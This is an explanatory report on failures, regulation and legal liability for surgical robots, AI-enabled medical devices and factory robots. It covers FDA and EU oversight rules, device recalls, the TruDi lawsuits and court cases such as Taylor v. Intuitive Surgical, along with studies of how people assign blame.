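| Instruments moved or switched on or off without a command, or didn't respond | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
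| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Lost or blurred picture | 275 | 18 | 0 |

System errors in surgical robots injured few patients, but in 62% of these reported cases the surgeon had to finish the operation by another method. A hospital therefore still needs a team that can operate without the robot.

Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated rates by dividing the number of reports by the manufacturer's figures for the number of operations. From 2004 to 2011, there were about 550 reported events per 100,000 operations a year, rising to about 1,000 in 2013. The robots probably hadn't become twice as dangerous, because the rate of injuries and deaths had stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 since 2007. Reports may have increased because the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012 and the robots attracted bad publicity in early 2013.

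Reports can also arrive years late. The FDA received 938 of the 1,391 injury reports in 2013 alone. When the researchers counted injuries by date of operation, the rate hardly changed from year to year, so many of those reports must have described earlier operations.

In robotic surgery, deaths were about nine times as common per operation in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. The first group of operations is also more dangerous without a robot. Only nine of the 144 death reports described a technical problem, but most contained little or no detail, so technical problems may have been involved in more of the deaths.

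### TruDi

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. According to Reuters, the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before that, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. By November 2025 the agency had received at least 100 more, and at least 10 people had reportedly suffered injuries.

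Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had misled surgeons about where their instruments were. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two others had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them also claims that the product was arguably safer before the change, that a surgeon had warned Acclarent of unresolved problems, and that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters couldn't verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says that it distributed TruDi but didn't design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or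 its AI and any injury.

The rise from eight reports to 100 is a good reason to investigate, but it can't settle the dispute. If surgeons used TruDi 12.5 times as often after the change as before it, the number of reports per use didn't rise. The lawsuits may also have prompted more reports, as publicity seems to have done for the da Vinci.

It also matters which part of TruDi failed. Acclarent said the machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated a path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Tracking the instrument is a separate function that TruDi had before 2021. An instrument shown in the wrong place could therefore come from an old problem, such as a poor match between the scan and the patient's head, unless the new software had also affected the tracking.

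To find out whether the change made TruDi less safe, investigators would need the number of operations with each software version. They could then compare hospitals that had updated with those that hadn't. They could also run recorded operations through both versions, and measure each version's errors on a model head where the instrument's true position is known. A fault that appeared only in the new version would be strong evidence against it, much as the fault Hager reproduced by typing was evidence against the Therac-25.

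Even that wouldn't prove what injured a particular patient. The two operations in the lawsuits had the same surgeon as well as the same software. For each one, investigators would need to know what the screen showed just before the artery tore and where the instrument actually was.

### What a machine's log can show

Many machines keep a timestamped log of commands, movements and alarms. A log from a teleoperated surgical robot can help investigators determine whether the surgeon or the machine caused a movement, if it records the surgeon's hand movements, the computer's commands and the instrument's movements separately.

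| What the log shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The hand moved and the instrument followed | The surgeon made the movement, perhaps by accident |
| The hand was still, but the computer commanded a movement | A software or sensor fault |
| The computer commanded nothing, but the instrument moved | A mechanical fault, or someone pushed the arm |
| The computer commanded a movement, but the instrument stayed still | A broken part or an obstruction |

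Recordings from the rabbit operations, for example, ruled out the learned software as the cause of the readings beyond the safety limit.

A factory log might show that someone closed a robot's gate, pressed reset three seconds later and started the robot. That would establish that the interlock had worked. It wouldn't show who pressed the button, unless workers had to identify themselves, or whether that person had looked inside the cell first. Similarly, a record that a surgeon approved a plan doesn't show that the surgeon read it.

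A log also depends on accurate sensors. In Tyler, the overdose overwhelmed the Therac-25's radiation detectors, so the machine displayed a dose that was far too low. A log based on those detectors would have recorded the same wrong number. But a record of each keystroke and the turntable's position could have revealed the eight-second pattern after the first accident. Users asked AECL for a printed record to help them diagnose faults, and the company replied that the computer didn't have enough memory.

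Investigators often have to combine logs from several machines, whose clocks may not match. If a drug pump's clock is two minutes behind the patient monitor's, a nurse who adjusted the pump a minute after an alarm will appear to have acted before it sounded. For machine-learning software, investigators also need the exact version, the images it received and the output it displayed. Otherwise, they can't reproduce the machine's decision after the next update.

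### Recalls of AI devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 60 of 950 medical devices that use AI (6.3%) were linked to 182 recalls. They counted a recall once for every device it covered, so there were fewer separate faults than recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 recalls.

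Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. This share measures how early recalls happen, not how often companies recall AI devices, and it looks larger because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. The first year still seems to be the riskiest. In an estimate that allows for how long each device had been on sale, companies recalled 3.4% of devices in the first year and another 3.1% over the next two years combined.

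Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Alternatively, their devices may have more users, who find more faults.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted 43 recalled devices among the 903 on a slightly earlier list. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. This gap became much less certain once the researchers allowed for other differences between the devices. Recalls were more strongly linked to reports that people had used a device in ways the manufacturer didn't expect. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports.

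Only 14 of the 43 recalled devices matched any report in the FDA's database, and 22 matched neither a report nor a European safety notice. Some matches may have failed because reporters wrote a device's name differently. But the gap is large enough to suggest that companies also learn of many faults in other ways, such as through their own tests or through complaints they never passed on.

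## What regulators require of machines and their supervisors

All the recalled AI devices in those studies had passed an FDA review. No US regulator reviews factory robots before they go on sale, so the employers who use them bear most of the legal responsibility. The European Union regulates both medical devices and factory robots before sale, and requires that a person be able to supervise some of those that use AI.

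### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as simple hand-held instruments, need no review. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a talk by an FDA official, describes the main review routes for the rest.

| Route | Devices | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly Class II (moderate risk), with a similar device already on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the older one |
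| De Novo | Novel devices of low or moderate risk | General rules plus special controls, which the FDA writes for that type of device, can keep it safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | Class III (high risk) | The device itself is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials |

To be substantially equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as the older one. If its technology differs, the company needs data showing that it is as safe and effective as the older device, and the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Once a device comes through De Novo, other companies can use it as the older device in their own 510(k) applications.

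FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) puts surgical robots in Class II. Agler warns that adding autonomy to a Class II device can change its class, and the device may then need premarket approval. None of the 49 surgical robots that Lee and colleagues counted needed it, including the three with level 3 autonomy. Sedasys, which could reduce a sedative's dose by itself, did need premarket approval.

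In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what it wants in applications for surgical robots. Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026) reports that the 50-page draft covers topics including the robot's delay, control of the instruments' position, cybersecurity, clinical data and training. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. Even final FDA guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that departs from it has to persuade the agency that its own approach is as good.

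### Agreeing on software changes in advance

SAGES argues that the device classes were designed for machines with fixed functions. A company can retrain AI software every few months, and it would normally have to submit a new application for each change that could significantly affect safety.

If the FDA agrees to a predetermined change control plan, a company can make the changes in the plan without applying again. The company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry, as Htin explains in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. The first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

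Suppose a plan lets a company retrain its polyp-finding software as long as the new version finds at least 95% of the polyps in a fixed set of test videos, with no more false alarms than before. The company couldn't use the plan to release a version that finds only 94%, or to turn the software into a tool for diagnosing cancer.

An update can pass such a test and still make supervision harder. The new version might find more polyps overall but miss a flat kind that the old one caught. Doctors who had learned the old version's weak points would then be looking for the wrong mistakes.

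### Where device regulation stops

American law leaves the practice of medicine to doctors, state medical boards and hospitals. A doctor can generally use a device for a purpose its label doesn't cover. The FDA can require a company to offer training, but each hospital decides how many operations a surgeon must do with a robot before working alone.

Remote surgery makes this division harder to manage. If a surgeon in Florida operates on a patient in Georgia, the FDA can assess how quickly the robot responds to the surgeon and what it does when the connection fails. Georgia decides whether the surgeon needs a licence there, and the hospital decides who stands beside the patient, ready to take over. The Society of Robotic Surgery (2026) asked a panel which questions about remote surgery concern the device and which concern infrastructure, licensing, payment, liability or hospital credentials.

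The FDA can influence staffing by attaching conditions to a device, as it did when it required an anaesthesia professional on site for Sedasys.

Some software needs no FDA review, partly because a person can check it. Agler lists four conditions for this exemption. The software must not process medical images or signals from the body, it must work with medical information, it must make recommendations to a health professional, and it must let that professional independently review the basis for them. The last condition does not require professionals to actually check the advice.

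### The FDA's open questions

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asks for comments and sets no requirements. Covington notes that the agency's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and that key guidance followed years later. The new paper also leaves unclear how its two axes of risk relate to the three device classes, so a company can't use the axes to work out which regulatory route its product needs.

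The suggested approach resembles how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standardised tests, and the company would then confirm its performance in clinical settings. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas for testing, including whether an AI agent that carries out several steps by itself stops for a person's approval before doing something irreversible, and whether software recognises emergencies. Software could fail on emergencies by reassuring a patient who needs urgent care or by sending everyone to hospital.

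The paper treats some advice as riskier than some actions. It ranks telling a patient how to adjust a background insulin dose as high in risk, even though the software only gives information. Functions that patients use directly may also rank as riskier, because patients often can't check the answer.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the company monitored it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get AI devices to market, strongly favours this. It argues that a trial tests one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can continue as the device and the patients change. That is a good reason to monitor more, but a weaker reason to test less, because spot checks can easily miss a device's rare errors, just as they can miss those of a factory's inspection filter.

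The FDA workshop on December 2 and 3, 2026 covered robots that interact with patients, either autonomously or under remote control. The agency wanted to hear about the experience of manufacturers, clinicians and patients to help it weigh benefits against risks. Agler's talk four months earlier gives a good idea of the agency's concerns. A machine may act on an error before anyone can override it, and people who handle a device less may lose track of the patient's condition. Agler also lists the risk that clinicians reject a machine's help when it is right, the opposite of automation bias. The suggested remedies include tests with users and bench, animal and clinical studies.

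### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act defines human oversight for high-risk AI systems and places most of the duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and the oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The provider can build safeguards into the machine, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both.

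The fourth paragraph lists what supervisors must be able to do. The examples in the table are illustrations, not part of the law.

| Clause | The supervisor must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | A technician knows that a camera can miss someone who is crouching |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | A radiologist takes care not to skim an image that the software tagged as normal |
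| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A surgeon knows that the tumour's edge on the screen is an estimate |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A nurse switches a ventilator back to manual settings |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A surgical robot turns off its cutting current and moves the hot tip away before it stops |

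Clause (e) is demanding for surgical robots, because stopping doesn't always make the patient safe. Clause (b) is much weaker. A provider could argue that a warning in the manual and a short course are enough, even though physicians with 20 hours of training followed wrong advice from ChatGPT. The article's fifth and last paragraph covers identifying people from biometric data, which these machines don't do.

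Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions and report serious problems.

### Which machines are high-risk, and when

AI in a physical machine is classed as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess that product before it is sold.

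Most medical AI meets both conditions. The EU's medical device rules sort devices into four main classes, and a notified body (an independent organisation approved by a government) must assess every device above the lowest class. The manufacturer needs clinical evidence and must keep collecting data after sale. Closed-loop machines whose own measurements largely determine the treatment are in the highest class. These rules apply whether or not a device uses AI. Article 14 also covers a robot that uses AI to plan a cut, but not one that copies the surgeon's movements with conventional software.

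An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for stand-alone uses and 12 months for products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| AI system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses that the Act lists, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency or monitors workers' performance | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
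| AI in medical devices, including surgical robots | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in factory machinery | 2 August 2027 | None under the AI Act itself; equivalent machinery rules due by 2 August 2028 |

Even then, Article 14 may not fully apply to medical devices. A new provision in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu allows limits on some of the Act's duties, including those in Article 14, where product law protects people at least as well. The European Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. The provision doesn't cover Article 26, so hospitals would still have to provide competent supervisors.

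### What changed for machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* confirms that the amendment didn't change this date. The manufacturer must assess the risks, remove or guard against them, document the work and declare that the machine complies. An integrator who builds a robot into a working installation has the same duties for the whole installation. An employer can also take on these duties by changing a machine in a way that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a new danger.

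Manufacturers can assess most robots themselves, but an outside body must assess any safety system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Under new requirements in the Regulation, machines that learn and act with some autonomy must stay within their defined task and space. People must be able to correct these machines at any time and, where relevant, the machines must communicate their planned actions to operators.

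IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* points out that much depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". If the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale, a camera whose model is fixed before sale could avoid the outside assessment, even though it would be just as likely to miss a crouching worker.

Before the amendment, a manufacturer could have needed one assessment under the AI Act for a safety component based on machine learning and another under the Machinery Regulation for the complete machine. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the separate AI assessment is no longer necessary. Instead, the Commission must write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE puts the saving at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized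 company. It is disappointed that makers of medical devices still face both sets of rules.

The trade union federation industriAll Europe says that the move "is not a technical adjustment", fears for workers' safety and objects to a weaker definition of "safety component". Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the gap before the new requirements exist. The gap is small compared with medical devices, whose AI duties don't begin until August 2028 either, but it would become serious if the Commission missed its deadline. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards.

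The Commission must carry over Article 14, along with duties such as the risk management, technical documentation and incident reporting listed in a memo from the Northern Ireland Assembly, but it doesn't have to carry over Article 26. A robot's manufacturer will therefore have to make supervision possible, but the AI rules won't require the factory to choose a competent supervisor. Whether the factory must do so will depend on general EU workplace law, which already requires employers to train people who use machines.

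### American factories

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It applies its general rules, which require employers to guard moving parts that could injure someone and to have a lockout procedure for maintenance. Workers can skip lockout for minor adjustments during normal production, but only if the adjustments are routine and other measures protect them effectively.

OSHA can use the general duty clause of a 1970 law when no specific rule covers a hazard. The clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce it, the agency must show that the employer or the industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

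Voluntary standards can help OSHA show that a hazard was known and that a practical safeguard existed. An employer who departs from the American version of ISO 10218, a safety standard for industrial robots, doesn't automatically break the law. But if the standard describes the hazard and a practical safeguard, the employer will find it hard to argue that nobody knew about either. A factory can also make the standard binding on its integrator by writing it into their contract.

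None of these rules relies much on someone watching the robot. That is a strength, because people often miss rare events. But no one outside the company reviews the safeguards before the robot starts work, so employers have to get them right on their own. OSHA can inspect a workplace at any time, though it often does so only after an injury or a complaint.

### Does the law ask for the impossible?

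Htin argues that laws such as the AI Act require a supervisor without ensuring that the supervisor can do the job, and that regulators set people up to fail when they demand something people can't do reliably. In a 2016 experiment that Htin cites, people in a simulated fire followed a robot towards a blocked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier and there was a clearly marked way out. Htin also cites a 2021 air crash in Indonesia in which the pilots didn't notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had failed.

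The EU AI Act requires more than a person's presence. Under Article 14, the provider has to make effective oversight possible, and under Article 26, the user has to supply a competent person with real authority. Other articles require the system itself to be accurate and robust, so oversight is meant to deal mainly with the risks that remain.

The Act addresses supervisors' abilities, but that doesn't show that supervision will work. The Act doesn't specify what share of errors a supervisor should catch or how many machines one person may watch. A provider can supply clear instructions, a good display and a stop button without measuring whether people notice when the machine is wrong.

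The FDA comes closer to measuring this, because it expects companies to test many devices with users. Its guidance recommends at least 15 people from each group of users, which is enough to find a confusing button but not to measure how often people miss an error. If all 15 caught a planted fault, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/15)). The agency wanted much stronger evidence on Sedasys, including the 866-patient study of whether staff responded to alarms.

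Htin would make companies legally responsible for designing around human limits. One suggestion, that people record their own reasoning before they see the machine's answer, might help in some settings, but in the heart-sound experiment, people who judged first did worse once the AI began to fail. Htin's proposal to train people on failures as well as normal use looks safer, and American railways already have to teach staff the limits of automatic train control. Neither proposal would help with errors that take half a second, for which the law would do better to require an interlock.

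### The rules applied to two robots

The AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet, reached the American market through the FDA's De Novo pathway, according to the trade guide *Robotic Surgery Devices*. The special controls for this type of device include clinical testing, as well as training for doctors in how to override or stop the jet.

Suppose the manufacturer of a machine that removes prostate tissue with a jet added AI that proposes which tissue to remove. In the United States, the manufacturer could apply for 510(k) clearance by comparing the new version with the old one, and could ask the FDA to agree in advance to later retraining. The FDA might want more evidence if the AI raised new safety questions. In the EU, the AI would be high-risk under the AI Act, and Article 14, on human oversight, is due to apply from 2 August 2028. The surgeon would need to know which kinds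 of prostate the AI handles badly and be able to redraw the AI's outline. The manufacturer would also have to plan for bleeding after the surgeon stops the jet. The hospital would have to choose a trained surgeon who is free to reject the AI's plan.

An employer in the United States needs no permission to install a robot that stacks boxes on pallets behind a fence with an interlocked gate. The employer must guard the robot, set up a lockout procedure and deal with any other recognised hazard. In the EU, the integrator can assess the installation and declare that it complies.

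If the plant replaced one side of the fence with a learned camera that stops the robot when it sees a person, the American employer still wouldn't need approval, but would have to show after an accident that the camera was an adequate guard. In the EU, the camera would be a safety component and would need an outside assessment if it counted as self-evolving. A European plant that made the change itself could legally become the manufacturer. If the camera only detected torn boxes, it wouldn't be a safety component, and Article 14 wouldn't apply.

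## Who answers when a supervised machine causes harm

A machine that meets every regulation can still injure someone, who must then find a person or company that legally owes compensation. Most claims rest on negligence or on a defective product. To prove negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. For a product claim, they must show instead that the machine was unsafe and that this caused the injury.

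### Six possible defendants

The table shows the usual claims in the United States. The details vary by state.

| Defendant | Usual claim | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Negligence | A reasonably careful surgeon would have acted differently, for example by rejecting the robot's plan |
| Hospital | Negligent credentialing, training or maintenance | The hospital let an unprepared surgeon use the robot, or kept it in poor condition |
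| Maker | Defective product or failure to warn | A flaw in the design, a faulty part or a missing warning made the machine unsafe |
| Software supplier | Defective product or negligence; courts disagree on whether software alone is a product | An error in the software caused the harm |
| Integrator | Defective product or negligence | The layout, guards or program left a danger that a safer installation would have removed |
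| Employer | Workers' compensation | The injury happened because of work; nobody has to be at fault |

Htin describes a common test for negligence, the Learned Hand formula. Under it, a defendant is negligent if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a last check of a bone-cutting robot's position costs $200 in theatre time, and without it one operation in 1,000 goes wrong, at a cost of $500,000. The expected harm is $500 per operation, so skipping the check looks negligent. But if the person doing the check catches only a fifth of the errors, the check prevents only $100 of expected harm per operation, and skipping it looks reasonable. Htin points out that the formula breaks down when a doctor has to verify a pattern in an image that people can't see, because no amount of effort would be enough.

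Federal law blocks many state-law claims about medical devices with premarket approval, but usually not those about devices with 510(k) clearance, which most surgical robots have. In factories, a company that only supplies a standard robot arm generally isn't liable for a dangerous installation unless the arm was defective or the company helped design the installation. The integrator is therefore often the more promising defendant.

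### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

In September 2008, a surgeon in Washington State used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate, and the operation went wrong. According to the state supreme court's ruling, *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), the surgeon had done 80 to 100 of these operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Intuitive, the robot's maker, advised surgeons to start with simple cases and told them to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and to tilt the patient steeply head-down.

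Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had already had three such operations. Because of Taylor's weight, the surgeon didn't use the steep tilt. During the operation Taylor's rectum tore, and the surgeon had to switch to open surgery. Afterwards Taylor could no longer walk without help, and died about four years later. A doctor testified that the complications had hastened Taylor's death.

The surgeon, the surgeon's practice and the hospital settled before the trial, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. In 2017 the supreme court threw out that verdict and ordered a new trial, because the judge should have told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital.

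A maker of medical products can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who is expected to pass on what matters. Lawyers call the doctor a learned intermediary. Intuitive, which made the surgical robot, argued that warning the surgeon also met its duty to the hospital. The court disagreed, because the hospital had bought the robot and decided who could use it. This hospital let surgeons work alone after two supervised operations, while two others in the state required three or four. Experts testified that surgeons become confident with the robot only after 150 to 250 operations. Justice Owens, writing for the majority, compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do.

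The court also held that strict liability applied to the warnings, so the new jury would decide whether the warnings were adequate, not whether Intuitive had been careless. Intuitive could still argue that the surgeon's decision to ignore clear warnings was a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the link between the maker's failure and the injury.

One justice dissented, agreeing that Intuitive had to warn the hospital but not that a patient could sue if it failed to. Taylor's estate had already settled with the hospital over its decision to let the surgeon operate. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the ruling an "unwarranted expansion" of the law. The law firm Morrison Foerster expected few other states to follow it.

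The majority seems right that a hospital can't set sensible training requirements without knowing a machine's risks. But the patient would still find it difficult to win on that basis, because they have to show that a better-informed hospital would have acted differently. In this case, the patient might have to show that the hospital would have required a third or fourth supervised operation, and that this would have prevented the injury.

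### Why factory workers sue the maker or integrator

In the United States, workers' compensation pays for an injured factory worker's medical treatment and part of their lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, the worker usually can't sue the employer for negligence and gets nothing for pain and suffering. Many states allow a lawsuit when the employer meant to cause the injury.

Workers can still sue companies other than their employer, and those suits can bring much larger sums. After a robot killed Robert Williams, a Ford employee, at one of the company's car plants in 1979, his family sued Litton Industries, whose subsidiary had built the robot system. They argued that the system lacked adequate safeguards, and in 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million.

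Workers' compensation pays most injured workers quickly, but it can put the cost on the wrong party. Suppose a plant manager disables the interlock on a gate to save time, and the robot crushes a technician's hand. The employer normally owes only workers' compensation, so the technician can claim full damages only from the robot's maker or integrator, for instance by arguing that the interlock was too easy to disable. That company will reply that the employer's change caused the injury, and if the jury agrees, the technician gets only the compensation payments.

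### Easier claims against makers in Europe

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. As under the 1985 directive it replaces, a claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

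Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it runs inside a robot or on a remote server. Its supplier can be liable alongside the maker of the whole machine. A maker can usually escape liability if the defect arose after the sale, but not if it came from software the maker still controls, including an update or a missing safety update. A company that substantially modifies a machine without the maker's involvement and then puts it into service can become liable as if it had made the machine.

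The directive also lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant documents and data if a claim is plausible. In some situations the court must also presume that part of the claimant's case is true, although the maker can try to disprove it.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker doesn't disclose evidence that it has to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or lacks a log that the law requires | The product was defective |
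| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both |

Under the directive, a court deciding whether a machine was safe enough must consider how people can be expected to use it. The directive's introduction gives the example of a machine operator losing concentration. Warnings can't make up for a defect. If a defect and somebody else's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim, so a maker can't pay a patient less because the surgeon should have caught the robot's error.

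The victim's own negligence can still reduce the payment, which could affect a worker who enters a robot's cell without locking out the robot. Only people, not companies, can claim, and damage to property used solely for work isn't covered. Older machines stay under the 1985 rules, but one that receives a substantial software update after the start date could come under the new rules.

Each EU country also has to write the directive into its own law. Five days before the deadline, Austria had consulted on a draft but had no government bill in parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

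Claims that a hospital supervised a machine carelessly fall under national negligence law, not the directive. A second EU proposal, from 2022, would have helped claimants by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member says the AI Act is enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act imposes oversight duties but doesn't provide compensation for harm, so it can't take the place of liability rules.

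### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little real control. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", because the operator protects the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where the operators got much of the early blame although their instruments had misled them.

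Htin applies the idea to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the pedestrian's family. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but later charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver eventually pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and received probation.

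The unequal outcome supports Elish, but the claim that the driver had little control fits less well, because the driver had a working brake and was there to watch the road. Federal investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's weak safety practices and poor supervision of its drivers. It seems fair to blame the driver for watching a programme, but not to treat that as the whole explanation, since attention predictably fades when a machine rarely fails.

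Taylor's case fits the moral crumple zone even less well, because the surgeon chose the patient, knew about the warnings and controlled every movement of the robot. The estate also pursued the hospital and the maker, which can usually pay more than an individual. In Robert Williams's case, the jury awarded damages against the company that built the robot. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that the moral crumple zone is more of a problem in criminal charges, discipline and public criticism than in claims for compensation.

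In a factory, the person nearest the machine is often the one who was hurt. A company may say that a worker died because they failed to lock out the power, when the plant's layout and production targets made lockout easy to skip. In most American states, the family can also recover less from the machine's manufacturer if the worker is found partly at fault.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

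Following a machine's advice would give doctors little protection if blame always fell on the nearest human. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether it does protect them, using a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The doctor had given either the standard dose or one five times as large, and an AI system had recommended either that dose or the other. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

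Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They added German adults and 248 German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave. Higher ratings are better for the doctor.

| Dose given | AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
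|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | The other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | The same | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | The other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For any given dose, every group rated the doctor higher when the AI had recommended that dose. Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points in 2020, whichever dose the doctor gave, but by only 0.42 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, though the two samples could also have differed in other ways. Among German adults, the AI's agreement made almost no difference when the dose was nonstandard.

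These results are evidence against a simple version of the moral crumple zone. They also suggest that the law may reward doctors for following a machine's advice, which is an unfortunate incentive when people already accept many of its wrong suggestions.

Disagreeing with an AI seems to affect judgments of liability more in radiology. Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. According to AZmed, which sells radiology software, 72.9% held the radiologist liable when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

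Participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when they were told how often the AI was wrong. When they learned that half of its flags were false alarms, the share holding the radiologist liable for ignoring a correct flag fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share fell from half to a third after participants learned how often scans that the AI called normal were abnormal. A hospital that wants to defend its radiologists fairly therefore needs to know its software's error rates.

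The order of work may also affect whether jurors blame the radiologist. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, in which the AI flagged a bleed and the radiologist wrongly called the scan normal. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when he or she read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after, although the error and the harm were the same. Reading twice may look more careful without catching more errors, since people who judged heart sounds before seeing a failing AI's answer did worse than those who saw its answer first.

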